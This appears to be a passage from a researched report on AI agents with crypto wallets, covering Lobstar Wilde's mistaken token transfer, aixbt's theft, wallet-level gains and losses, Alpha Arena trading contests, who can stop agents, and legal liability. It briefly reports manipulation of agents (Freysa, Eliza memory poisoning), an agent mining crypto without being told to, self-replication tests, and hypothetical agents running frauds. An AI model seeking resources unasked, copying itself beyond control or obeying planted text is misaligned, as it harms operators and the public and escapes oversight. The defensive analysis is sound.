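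The agent later wrote that it had intended to send $4, according to ForkLog, but this doesn't settle the matter because a language model's explanation of an earlier action may be invented. Pash had records of the session, but he also had an interest in the publicity, since every trade in LOBSTAR paid a fee into the agent's wallet. Edge & Node's *the 450000 lesson no one asked for* acknowledges that the affair may have been marketing but argues that the danger is real either way.

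### What the tokens fetched

The recipient got about $40,000, or 9% of the tokens' paper value. Sources disagree on how many tokens he sold. Whale Alert says he sold some of them, while Edge & Node says he sold "the stack" almost immediately.

The price allows a rough check on how many tokens were sold. LOBSTAR was worth about 0.84 cents before the transfer, and COIN360 reports a low of 0.38 cents before it recovered. Under the constant-product rule, selling all 52.4 million tokens in a single pool for $40,000 would have cut the price by more than 99%. A sale of about 7 million tokens would explain both the $40,000 and the 0.38 cents. This supports Whale Alert's account, unless new buyers arrived quickly enough to support the price during a larger sale.

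Whale Alert reports that LOBSTAR rose by 32%, and Edge & Node puts the rise at more than 30%. Marino and Juels write that the mistake made the price of SOL jump by 32%, but they appear to have confused the two tokens. COIN360 gives a figure of 190% for LOBSTAR, measured from the low of 0.38 cents to a peak of 1.1 cents. Measured from the price before the transfer, the same peak is a rise of about 31%, which is consistent with the other LOBSTAR figures.

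At the peak price of 1.1 cents, the tokens the agent had given away were worth about $577,000 on paper. Pash says fees from the extra trading helped lift the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of the day. The mistake may therefore have earned the agent more than it could have made by selling the tokens, though this depended on many people finding the mistake funny.

### A defence for each cause

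Agents can lose money through the model's own error, through deception of the model, or through theft of the accounts that control it.

| Cause | Case | Defences that address it | Defences that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Lobstar Wilde | A limit on the dollar value of each payment, and code that compares the amount with the request | Better passwords, or training against hostile text |
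| Deception of the model | Freysa and the Eliza tests | Approved recipients, confirmation outside the chat, protected memory, and training | Better passwords, or hiding the private key from the model |
| Account theft | aixbt, on its maintainer's account | A second login factor, and limits that the control panel cannot change | A model that distrusts strangers |

**Model error** is the easiest of these to catch with ordinary code. Romandini and colleagues note that agents which turn a user's commands into transactions often check the details and ask for confirmation first. Lobstar Wilde had no such check. A $500 limit on each payment would have blocked the transfer if the software priced the tokens in dollars, but a limit set only in SOL would have missed it. The program could also have recorded the balance before and after the purchase and let the agent send only the difference.

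Preventing **deception** requires checks that the attacker's text can't influence. Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses, or confirmation by email or phone, outside the conversation the attacker may have corrupted. They acknowledge that such checks make an agent less useful. An agent that tips strangers, for example, can't use a fixed list. Attackers may also find a way to edit the list or trick the person who confirms.

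Developers also need to protect the agent's memory, for instance by keeping each user's history separate and checking who wrote an entry before the model relies on it. Separate histories would have stopped the Discord attack from reaching the user on X. They would not have helped Lobstar Wilde, because its memory was missing one important fact but contained nothing false.

An agent's dashboard needs the same protection against account theft as any company's control panel. If aixbt's maintainer is right, a second login factor might have kept the intruder out. The spending rules described for AgentKit and similar kits would have limited the loss only if the intruder couldn't change them from the same dashboard. The loss was limited to the simulation wallet because it was separate from the agent's other systems.

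Limiting the size of payments helps against all three causes, because the limit works even if nobody knows why a payment is wrong. It would not have suited Freysa, whose game required the agent to be able to release the whole prize at once. An operator guarding a real treasury could leave out the release tool or let only a person use it.

### Why the money didn't come back

All three agents' wallets produced valid signatures, so the networks processed the payments like any others, and there was no bank to reverse them. Identity checks at exchanges can help trace a thief, but Marino and Juels note that people can choose exchanges that enforce them poorly.

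aixbt's team lost ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. Anyone could see the address that received it, but only its key could send the ether back. By replacing the agent's keys the team protected whatever remained and did nothing to recover the 55.5 ether. An exchange might have been able to hold the money if the attacker had deposited it there, but the team would have had to alert the exchange first.

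Lobstar Wilde's operator knew the recipient's X name and could have asked for the tokens back. But any tokens the recipient had sold now belonged to traders who had bought them on the open market. Even if the recipient had returned the $40,000, it would not have bought back the same number of tokens after the price recovered. In Freysa's case there was nothing to reclaim, because the winner had done what the game invited players to do.

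An operator's best chance to correct a payment is therefore before the wallet signs it. Software could hold any unusually large payment for an hour and alert a person, who could cancel it. Lobstar Wilde's tip could have waited an hour without harm. The delay would be less practical for a trading agent, because the price may move during that hour.

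## Across the cases: where the money came from and who kept it

Money reached the agents in these cases, or the people around them, in five ways. Several agents had more than one source.

| Source | Main examples | Amounts reported | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde | $50,000 in bitcoin, then tokens with a paper value of $43 million; 5% of all LOBSTAR | The agents' wallets |
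| Token sales | ai16z, agents on Virtuals | 4,420 SOL; about 42,000 VIRTUAL for each agent that graduated | ai16z's fund; the trading pools of the Virtuals tokens |
| Trading fees | Virtuals, Lobstar Wilde | $529,198 on Virtuals in one month of 2026 | Virtuals and the agents' creators; Lobstar Wilde's wallet |
| Investment gains | ai16z | Assets of up to $22.96 million, including donated tokens | The fund |
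| Payment for services | Agents on Virtuals' marketplace, x402 sellers, Freysa | $4.08 million in total on the marketplace; a prize of about $47,000 from Freysa's players | The sellers; the winner of Freysa's game |

A successful token sale did not always give the agent money to spend. On Virtuals' 2024 launch curve, buyers' money went into the pool where the token traded, so the agent got some of it only if it held tokens and sold them.

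Few of the projects that called themselves investment agents invested pooled money. Yu and colleagues found 1,035 crypto projects that presented themselves as AI traders or advisers and examined ten of the most prominent. Three traded actively with pooled funds, two put customers' money into passive strategies such as lending, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades.

### Gains and losses of 925,323 wallets

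The same study has the best evidence on who kept the money. Yu and colleagues followed 11 projects on Solana, including ai16z and six smaller projects built on Eliza, plus Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. They left out Virtuals because people there had to buy VIRTUAL before any agent's token, which made it hard to link a holding of VIRTUAL to a particular agent. For each project, they calculated the treasury's gains and, separately, those of every wallet that had held the token.

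The researchers could see each wallet's balance at the end of each day, but not its individual trades. They counted any increase as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale, and they matched each sale with the oldest tokens in the wallet.

Suppose a wallet receives 1,000 tokens when the price is $1 and another 1,000 when it is $3. Later, 1,500 tokens leave when the price is $4. The gain is $3 on each of the first 1,000 and $1 on each of the next 500, or $3,500. If the price then falls to 50 cents, the loss on the remaining 500 tokens, which were received at $3 each, is $1,250, and the wallet's total gain is $2,250.

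At the end of February 2026 the treasuries were up $34.3 million in total and the holders were down $191.7 million. The holders' results varied a great deal between projects:

| Project | Wallets | Total gain or loss | Median wallet | Share of wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
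| ai16z | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million | −$29.69 | 6.2% |
| The other seven | 81,642 | −$53.9 million | $0.00 to −$21.05 | 4.3% to 27.5% |

The last three totals are the average result per wallet multiplied by the number of wallets. By this calculation, Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets but more than 85% of the net loss. One wallet lost $56.7 million of that, in a token whose market capitalisation never exceeded $275 million.

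One investor probably did not pay that much. If a project gives its team tokens when the price is high, the method counts them as bought at that price. If the price then falls, the method records a loss for someone who paid nothing. A single wallet could also belong to an exchange and hold the tokens of thousands of customers. The $191.7 million is therefore a rough figure, and most of it depends on one small project.

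The net figure is also much smaller than the total gains and losses behind it. Of the 925,323 wallets, 259,016 made money. The top 1% of these winners, 2,590 wallets, took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. The other winners averaged about $1,600. These figures imply total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion.

When one holder sells a token to another, the buyer's money goes to the seller and the agent earns nothing. Since prices had fallen so far by February 2026, most of the $2.2 billion must have come from tokens that the winners had already sold or moved. The buyers were mostly other people betting on the same token. Yu and colleagues think the biggest winners were probably early insiders and large investors, but they did not identify who owned the winning wallets.

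Truth Terminal's holders did well as a group, but more than half of their wallets lost money. The median loss was a cent, which suggests that very many wallets held only trivial amounts. ai16z's median loss was also small, at under $4, and most people in the study had no large gain or loss.

### What the treasuries kept

The treasuries' $34.3 million gain is less reliable than it looks. The method counts some transfers as sales, which may have inflated the profit of ai16z's fund. It also counts each gift as a purchase at that day's price, which understates profit. As a result, the study shows a loss for Truth Terminal's treasury, although the bot received its tokens for free.

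Even taken at face value, the treasuries' gain was small. The 2,590 most successful wallets made about 53 times as much as all 11 treasuries together. A treasury usually held a mixture of other small tokens, while the project's token holders owned its own token, so the treasury could do well while the holders lost money, or the reverse.

The paper gives two figures for the holders' peak gains, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion, and doesn't explain the difference. It also puts the gains of ai16z's holders alone at $2.45 billion at one point, so the lower figure may cover only them. Either way, most of the gains were unrealised. ai16z's market capitalisation peaked at $2.72 billion, but its holders could not all have sold at that price.

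On average, the tokens fell 93% from their peaks. Some of this was a general decline in crypto, since SOL fell 54% from its peak to its lowest point in the study period. Yu and colleagues call the agent tokens' decline nearly twice as severe, which understates the difference for investors. At the low point, $100 invested at the peak was worth $46 in SOL and $7 in a typical agent token.

Two of the paper's three authors work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain developer. Their employers would benefit if the public thought well of agent projects, so the poor results are unlikely to reflect bias, but the paper's interpretation of them deserves more caution. The paper notes that the pattern of gains resembles that of Ponzi schemes, in which early investors profit from later investors' money, but stresses that it is not accusing the projects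 of fraud. It attributes the results to an immature market and says the underlying model isn't necessarily flawed. The data would also fit a less hopeful explanation, that most of these tokens never had a way to pay their holders.

### Why tokens outlast their agents

Most agent tokens kept trading after the crash. Shen and colleagues used archived web pages to list 275 tokens that had a market value on 6 April 2025, and looked them up again on 1 September 2026. Of these, 195 (70.9%) still traded, and the total value had fallen by 36.4%. The 80 tokens that had disappeared accounted for only $236 million of the $6.6 billion decline. Nearly all the rest came from lower prices for tokens that still traded.

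This fall is smaller than the 93% that Yu and colleagues found, partly because the follow-up began in April 2025, when prices were already far below their January peaks. The 275 tokens also include large blockchain and computing projects that are not agents.

Together, 59 surviving tokens kept 76% of their April 2025 value, but the median token kept only 21.8%. Two large projects, the general-purpose blockchain NEAR Protocol and the AI service Venice.ai, made up 70.5% of the remaining value, and without them the group kept 38%. Trading agents kept a median of 9%, though the sample included only a few. A token that had already lost 80% by April 2025 and then kept 21.8% of the remainder would be down about 96% from its peak, close to the other study's average.

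A token can outlast its agent because the two run on different machines. An agent needs a server and a language model, which somebody has to pay for. The token and its liquidity pool are smart contracts, which the blockchain's nodes keep available. If the operator stops paying for the server, the agent stops posting and trading at once, but anyone can still buy or sell the token at the pool's price.

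An agent's operator can't easily end trading in its token. On Virtuals, for example, the platform locks its claim on a graduated token's liquidity pool for ten years. A token can therefore keep a market capitalisation, based on occasional small trades, for years after its agent stops running.

Shen and colleagues looked for such cases among 364 projects that had both a token and public code. They called a token live if its market capitalisation was above $1 million, and the code live if someone had updated it in the past 180 days.

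| | Code updated recently | Code not updated |
|---|---|---|
| Token above $1 million | 120 projects | 50 projects |
| Token at or below $1 million | 107 projects | 87 projects |

The 50 projects with a valuable token and old code are the most likely to have kept their token's value after their agent stopped running. Some of these agents may still be running, since finished software can work for months without changes and developers can keep newer code private. The 107 projects with a worthless token and recent code show that developers don't always give up when their token has no value. The 70.9% survival rate therefore shows that it takes little to keep a token in existence, but it is weak evidence of how many agents still work.

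### Can language models trade profitably?

An agent that traded well could earn money without relying on public interest in itself. The treasuries are a poor test of trading skill because their results mix trading with gifts and transfers, and people may have made some of the trades. The company Nof1 ran a cleaner test, Alpha Arena, in which language models traded real money with equal stakes and no human help.

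Nof1 had a good reason to use live markets. Investors usually test a strategy on past prices, but a language model's training data may include information about those prices. For example, a model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 can draw on accounts of that month's market crash.

The first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000, the same instructions and the same market data, but no news. They traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. These contracts follow a coin's price and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money. The models could take positions of up to 20 times their stake. At that limit, $1,000 controls a $20,000 position, and a 5% move in the wrong direction loses the whole $1,000.

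Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a reposted trade article, gives all six returns:

| Model | Return | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,734 |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,200, a loss of 28%. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* both report that four of the six lost money and that GPT-5 lost the most.

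Some of the losses came from trading too often. Qwen made 43 trades in the season and Gemini made 238. Exchanges charge a fee on the whole position, including the borrowed part. At a fee of 0.05%, each trade on a $20,000 position costs $10, so 238 trades cost $2,380, nearly a quarter of a $10,000 stake. The actual positions varied in size, but fees like these can cause a model to lose heavily even if its guesses about prices are no worse than chance.

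The next round, Season 1.5, began in November 2025 and ran for about two weeks. This time eight models traded tokens that tracked the prices of American technology stocks in four contests, starting each one with $10,000. In the baseline contest, they traded on a variety of signals without extra constraints. Another contest set strict limits on losses, a third showed the models how their rivals were doing, and the last involved heavy borrowing. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and about a third of the $320,000 was gone by the end.

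The first season's rankings did not carry over to the second. Grok had lost 45% in the first season, but a newer version performed best in the second, gaining 34.59% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results and 12.11% across all four contests. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, which had traded carefully to win the first season, made 1,418 under the same instructions. Luck could explain the change of winner, but the models and the market had also changed.

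The results are too few to measure skill precisely. Season 1.5 produced 32 results, but all the models traded the same handful of stocks over the same two weeks, so one bad day could hurt most of them at once. The first season also had no comparison with buying and holding bitcoin. Nof1 plans longer tests with such comparisons. Season 2, which will give models web search and more time to reason, had not started when Sina described the plans, so the latest results still come from 2025 models.

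Other contests had similar results. Business Standard reports that at least one model made money in each of the 11 contests tracked by the financial blog Flat Circle, but the median model made money in only two.

Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, says that "LLMs can’t really make money by themselves" and that they need elaborate software and data around them. He has a commercial interest in this view, because Nof1 is building a system that helps people create trading agents. But Yu and colleagues cite some independent support for it, a live trading test by Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) in which the design of the surrounding software affected profits more than the choice of language model.

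Public contests may also understate what models can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and cheaper trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but says anyone who built one would keep quiet about it. Models show some skill at narrower tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, but a correct prediction earns money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

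This evidence makes it unlikely that trading skill produced the fortunes of 2024. The agents active that year ran on earlier models, and most had no reliable way to trade.

### Agents that look for money unasked

Marino and Juels report that Alibaba researchers found an agent under development using computing power to earn cryptocurrency, known as mining, without being told to. This is evidence that an agent can start seeking resources by itself, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much such an agent could earn.

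Marino and Juels explain that safety researchers test for this because money helps with almost any goal. A system with quite different aims may still try to get some. It could also use money to pay for servers to run copies of itself, so tests of whether models can copy themselves have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

That check is sensible but covers only the easy part, since any program that can pick a random number can create a wallet. The agents in these cases had much more trouble getting strangers to pay for their work. A test that asked a model to earn $100 from people who didn't know it was an AI would therefore be far more informative, but also harder to run ethically.

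### How far attention explains the gains

The dates of the peaks are strong evidence that attention drove the prices. Yu and colleagues list the highest market capitalisation of ten agent tokens on Eliza and Virtuals, and seven of the ten peaked between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. The projects held different assets and had different developers, so a wave of public interest in AI agents explains the timing much better than seven agents all happening to do their best work in the same three weeks.

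The treasuries usually reached their highest value days or weeks after their tokens peaked. If good investments had driven up the tokens, the treasuries should have grown first.

Token prices also had little connection with what the agents owned. At its peak, the trading agent Axelrod's token was worth about 10,000 times the most its treasury ever held. The paper gives the same ratio for Vader AI, another agent on Virtuals, although its own figures work out to about 5,200. By contrast, the tokens of large crypto exchanges and lending services are worth less than the assets customers have deposited with them.

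A high ratio doesn't prove that a price is unreasonable. Investors often pay far more for a software company than its assets are worth because they expect future profits. But most holders of agent tokens, unlike shareholders, had no claim on future profits, so even those who correctly bet that software such as Eliza would succeed might not have made money.

Payments for services were tiny in comparison. The agents on Virtuals' marketplace have reportedly earned $4.08 million, and the most generous estimate of independent x402 trade on Base is $20.26 million. The total, about $24 million, is roughly 1% of the $2.2 billion that the winning wallets gained on just 11 tokens. The figures cover different periods and projects, but they would have to change enormously for services to be the main source of the gains.

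Attention and work overlap somewhat, however. Truth Terminal's jokes drew attention to it, and holding an audience is also an entertainer's work, so the bot's posts probably had some value as entertainment. But hardly anyone paid for them directly. People bought tokens instead, and the price depended on what the next buyer would pay.

Freysa is the main exception. Its 195 players paid to send the agent a total of 482 messages. They were also paying for a chance at the prize, but they were buying something the agent itself provided.

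## Across the cases: who could stop an agent or take its money

In each of these cases, people could switch off the agent, but fewer of them could also take its money. An agent needed someone or something to sign its payments, a server for its software, a language model and usually a social network, and these often came from different parties.

| Case | Who could sign for the money | Who ran the server | Language model | Audience or platform | Who could end it |
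|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, later a foundation's custodians | Ayrey | His own version of Meta's Llama | X | Ayrey; X could end the posts |
| Luna | Probably Virtuals | Probably Virtuals | Not reported | X and TikTok | Virtuals |
| ai16z's AI Marc | Shaw's team | The team | The developers' choice | Discord and X | The team |
| Agent with a wallet hosted by Coinbase | Coinbase's enclave, for anyone with the credentials | The operator | The operator's choice | Varies | The operator; Coinbase could stop payments |
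| tee_hee_he | Only the sealed program | The developers | Through OpenRouter | X | The developers or OpenRouter; X could end the posts |
| Spore.fun | Sealed programs that developers could replace | Phala | In Phala's enclaves | X and pump.fun | The developers or Phala |
| Buyer using x402 | The operator, or a wallet provider | The operator | Any, or none | Sellers and facilitators | The operator; Circle could freeze the USDC |
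| Freysa | Not established | Probably its developers | Not reported | Paying players | Its developers |
| aixbt | Its team | Its team | Not reported | X | Its team |
| Lobstar Wilde | The agent and Pash | Pash | An outside provider | X | Pash or the model provider |

Some entries for Luna and Freysa are inferences from who built and promoted them.

Ayrey could have stopped Truth Terminal or spent its tokens. The builders of tee_hee_he could probably only cut the power. Coinbase can block payments from a wallet it hosts but probably can't take the money in it.

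Lobstar Wilde's model provider accidentally stopped the agent by rejecting its requests, and it could do nothing until Pash started a new session. Meta could not have stopped Truth Terminal this way, because anyone who has downloaded Llama can keep running it.

### The token, the money and the agent can end at different times

In August 2026 Shaw announced that Eliza's token was dead and its foundation was closing, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). His team had used the remaining treasury and other available funds to settle a lawsuit by token holders. Shaw kept the software, which he says he owns, and plans to continue developing it without a token.

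He used "dead" to mean that the foundation would no longer support the token or buy any back. This doesn't remove the token from the blockchain. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's market capitalisation at about $305,000, down from $2.5 billion. The headline names ai16z, which the elizaOS token was meant to replace, so the figure may not include elizaOS.

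The order was different for the other agents. When tee_hee_he's machine shut down for good, any ether in its wallet probably stayed on the ledger with nobody able to spend it. Truth Terminal was still posting in October 2025, when *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) described it. The next month, however, a study found only $17,485 under its management.

Switching off an agent's server ends the agent but leaves its money and token where they are. Freezing an agent's stablecoins stops it from spending them, but it can keep posting and the public can keep trading its token.

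### The argument that crypto creates new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that agents with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money can't. They start from four properties of blockchains:

- No central party controls payments. A government can order a bank to halt a transfer, but to halt one on a blockchain someone would need to control most of the network's nodes.
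- Nobody can normally reverse a payment or delete a smart contract.
- Addresses are pseudonymous, so the ledger doesn't show who is paying, or whether the payer is a person or a program.
- Contracts pay automatically once someone meets their conditions. The two sides don't have to trust each other or rely on a court.

Human criminals have used all four properties for years, but Marino and Juels argue that agents add risks of their own. Developers can run agents in great numbers, and agents make errors and may pursue goals that nobody intended, including getting money as a step towards something else.

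The first of their three harms is "autonomy", meaning that people can't stop or undo what the agent does. In their example, an agent starts a pyramid scheme on a smart contract, which can keep taking money from new victims after the operator switches the agent off. This category also includes conduct that looks harmless. An agent might trade coins normally for months to pay for computers that it later uses in a cyberattack, and no single trade would give anyone a reason to step in.

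The second harm is "anonymity". If investigators can't trace a contract to the agent that wrote it, they can't shut the agent down, and it may publish more contracts. Researchers also can't count the schemes that agents are running, so they can't judge how strict the rules should be.

The third harm, "automaticity", concerns those who help the agent. An agent could put money into a contract that offers a reward for a crime, and the offer could remain open after the agent is gone. Criminals could read the contract to check that it will pay them, whereas they usually have good reason to doubt a stranger's promise. Honest businesses might also help, for example by selling computing time without knowing that the customer is a program.

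This last harm depends on an oracle, a service that feeds a contract information about outside events, because the contract has no other way to confirm that the crime has taken place. The people who run a well-known oracle could refuse to report on such an offer, although an agent might find or build another.

### The reply that a wallet doesn't free an agent

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim among the misconceptions and half-truths in their survey, and say it confuses two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. In blockchain, an autonomous program is one that outsiders can't tamper with, censor or shut down.

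A wallet gives an agent neither kind of autonomy, because it doesn't make the model more intelligent or prevent whoever administers the server from turning it off. It only lets the agent make payments without a person approving each one, which banks and card companies can also offer. Blockchains do have an advantage in neutrality, according to the survey, since a network treats an agent's payment the same as a person's.

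Juels is an author of both papers, and the survey also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", so the two arguments are closer than they first appear. The survey corrects a sales claim about what a wallet does for an agent, while Marino and Juels address what happens to everyone else after the agent has paid or published something.

The cases differ in how much it helps to switch off the server. Doing so prevents further payments, which is a strong answer to the fear of an agent that nobody can stop. It doesn't return money already sent or remove a pyramid scheme from the blockchain. It also requires somebody with the power to do it, and an agent on a network of enclaves such as Oasis's may have no single administrator.

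### What has happened and what is still a forecast

| Claim | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|
| No company can block a payment | True for ether or SOL when the operator holds the key; false for USDC and for hosted wallets |
| Nobody can reverse a payment | Supported by the losses of aixbt and Lobstar Wilde |
| Addresses hide who is paying | Supported by x402's payment records, but the best-known agents had known operators |
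| Contracts let strangers deal without trust | Seen in ordinary business, such as escrow on Virtuals' marketplace |
| Nobody can switch off a harmful agent | No example |
| Nobody can trace a harmful agent | No example, but one would be hard to detect |
| An agent recruits criminals through a contract | No example |

The premises have much better support than the harms, above all the claim that nobody can reverse a payment.

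The evidence on pseudonymity is mixed. Yu and colleagues report that identifiable teams or DAOs ran all the agents in their sample. But they chose prominent projects that offered a public service, and an agent that needs customers or fans has to advertise. An agent quietly trading to pay for something harmful would not have been in the sample, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that no such agents exist.

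Other people involved with the agents were often harder to identify than the operators. Nobody has publicly identified the person who created GOAT or the attacker who took aixbt's ether.

As for agents that nobody can switch off, Allen and colleagues cite tests by Pan and colleagues in which existing models made a separate running copy of themselves on the same machine. Copying themselves onto outside servers was harder. In tests by Black and colleagues, models could do many of the steps, such as renting a server from a cloud company, but failed to complete the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that the companies that rent out servers are an important safeguard, even against an agent with plenty of money.

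### Controls on the agents' money and software

Stablecoin issuers have the most direct control, because they can freeze the coins held at an address. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, another large issuer, do freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests.

A freeze would have been little use in most of these cases, because aixbt and Freysa paid out ether, Lobstar Wilde sent a memecoin, and Truth Terminal and ai16z held mostly memecoins. But nearly all the money in x402 is USDC, which Circle can freeze. In the lnpay group, for example, 337 wallets got their money from one address. Circle could have blocked that address and cut off new money to all of them, though each wallet could still have spent what it already held.

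Marino and Juels point out that exchanges' identity checks matter less as more sellers accept stablecoins directly. An agent that pays for its computing in USDC may never need an exchange. They also warn that people can avoid some of these controls, and that agents might learn to do so too.

US rules on money transmission mostly apply to businesses that convert crypto into ordinary money. According to Allen and colleagues, in 2013 the Treasury bureau FinCEN treated businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but did not treat ordinary users that way. By that reasoning, an agent that spends its own coins looks like a user.

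The position is less clear for an agent that runs a financial service for other people. In 2019 FinCEN classed mixers, services that make coins hard to trace, as money transmitters. Prosecutors used this against Roman Storm in the case over the mixer Tornado Cash. The survey says they based their argument more on his work keeping the service running than on his having written its code. If courts applied the same reasoning to agents, the developers who kept patching Spore.fun would be easier to hold responsible than someone who published agent software and then stopped working on it. The survey says it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue if no human directs an agent's payments.

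X and the holders could both put pressure on these projects without a private key, because the people running the projects had accounts, a company and a legal duty to answer a complaint. X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs and Shaw, without warning according to the complaint reported in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions*. The holders' lawsuit then took what remained of the treasury.

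### Who owned the money in law

Software is not a legal person, so it can't own a wallet, owe tax or defend a lawsuit. Someone else has to do these things, and that person is not always the one who can sign the wallet's transactions.

Andreessen's grant is relatively simple, since he said he had given it to both Truth Terminal and Ayrey, and only Ayrey could legally receive it. The memecoins are harder because strangers sent them to "the bot" without any agreement, and Ayrey said he was looking after them for it. The Truth Collective, a foundation he set up in early 2025, is meant to settle this. It will manage the bot's crypto and intellectual property until AIs can own property and pay taxes, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Nobody knows when or whether that will happen, so the arrangement could last indefinitely.

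Control of a wallet's money can also be completely separate from legal ownership of it. Whoever took aixbt's ether could spend it but had no right to it. The builders of tee_hee_he may have had a good legal claim to its ether, but a court could have obtained the key from the sealed program only by ordering someone to change the program or break into the enclave.

On Virtuals, whoever holds an agent's NFT controls its account, while the thousands of people who hold its token don't automatically own any of it. The NFT holder is therefore the more obvious target for a claim against the agent.

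Fortune (2026) reported in July that Delaware, the US state with the most experience of forming companies, is considering a new legal entity called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court in its own name. The state plans to test the idea under supervision first.

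An AIC could own a wallet, which would settle who owns it without making the agent a legal person. The AIC's one member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. That would help an agent's victims, because a claim against a company with no money is worth little. Somebody outside the software would also remain responsible for it.

### Liability for promoting a token

Whether a promoter has broken US securities law depends partly on the Howey test, which comes from a 1946 Supreme Court decision. Under the test, a sale is an investment contract, and so a security, if people invest in an enterprise and reasonably expect profits from other people's efforts. In their 2025 statement, SEC staff said memecoins fail both parts because promoters don't pool buyers' money to build anything and the price depends on speculation. They added that hyping a coin on social media and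 getting exchanges to list it would probably not change this.

GOAT fits that description well. Its creator promised no business, and Truth Terminal and its followers did little beyond talking about it. ai16z fits badly, since buyers paid 4,420 SOL into a common fund and expected its trading to make them money. The statement doesn't cover products that are memecoins in name only. Agent tokens on Virtuals fall between GOAT and ai16z, because the buyers' money stayed in a trading pool but the platform had described a plan for agents' earnings to raise the token's price.

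A fund run by an agent also raises the question of whether a program's efforts count as the efforts of others. Shaw's team built the agent, chose its rules and carried out its early trades, so a court could probably have avoided the question by looking at the team's efforts instead. That would be harder if the developers had really given up control.

The March 2026 interpretation by the SEC and CFTC has more weight than the staff's statement because it gives the SEC's own view. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says it commits the SEC to applying securities law in line with that view, including when it brings cases. The interpretation classes bitcoin, ether and Solana's currency as digital commodities, which, like memecoins, are not securities. Some crypto assets that are not securities could still count as commodities under the law that the CFTC enforces, according to the SEC's fact sheet. The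 Howey test remains binding, so a seller can still be liable under securities law for offering a token that is not itself a security as a share in somebody's business.

Securities law is only one risk. The SEC staff noted that other federal and state laws still apply to fraud involving memecoins. Burwick Law filed the lawsuit against ai16z in a New York federal court in April 2026, and The Block lists claims of false advertising, deceptive practices, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment, none of which requires the token to be a security. The suit alleged that the project had advertised a fund run by an independent agent when Shaw and other insiders controlled it, and that the later change of token had diluted holders' stakes.

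Shaw called the claims ridiculous and said the team settled because it couldn't afford to fight. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, but the project's own notes support part of the first claim, since they show the agent could not yet trade when the fund launched.

The holders can't have recovered much. The Block doesn't give the size of the settlement, but the fund's last reported balance, in November 2025, was $138,957. That would be about 43 cents for each of the 323,320 wallets that had held the token.

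Victims may get nothing if they can't find the person who made the promises. In March 2026, a judge in the same court dismissed a case brought by buyers of "scam tokens", according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims*. The issuers were unidentified, and the buyers had instead sued the creator of the decentralised exchange where the tokens traded, and its chief executive. The decision may reassure companies whose software other people use to trade agent tokens, but it is less help to a platform that makes its own claims about an agent, as Virtuals did with Luna.

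### Safeguards and their costs

Marino and Juels propose that developers test an agent before giving it access to cryptocurrency, to see whether it tends to publish fraudulent contracts or hide its payments. They also want developers to test every agent before release, even one without a wallet, to see whether it can learn to use a blockchain by itself. Such tests take time and money, and a developer who intends to cheat the public has no reason to run them. An agent may also behave differently once it is dealing with real people.

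Proposed safeguards include spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, payments that someone can reverse, and kill switches for contracts that agents publish. All of these restore some of the central control that blockchains removed. If a payment can be reversed for a day, the seller has to wait a day or risk delivering without being paid, which would make one-cent purchases through x402 impractical. Anyone who holds or steals a contract's kill switch can also use it to shut down an honest service.

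Marino and Juels would apply these restrictions mainly to agents, so that human users of blockchains accept them. But as they argue themselves, blockchain addresses are pseudonymous, so a network can't identify which ones belong to agents. The restrictions would work for operators who cooperate, such as Pash or the aixbt team, but not for the hidden agents that worry Marino and Juels most.

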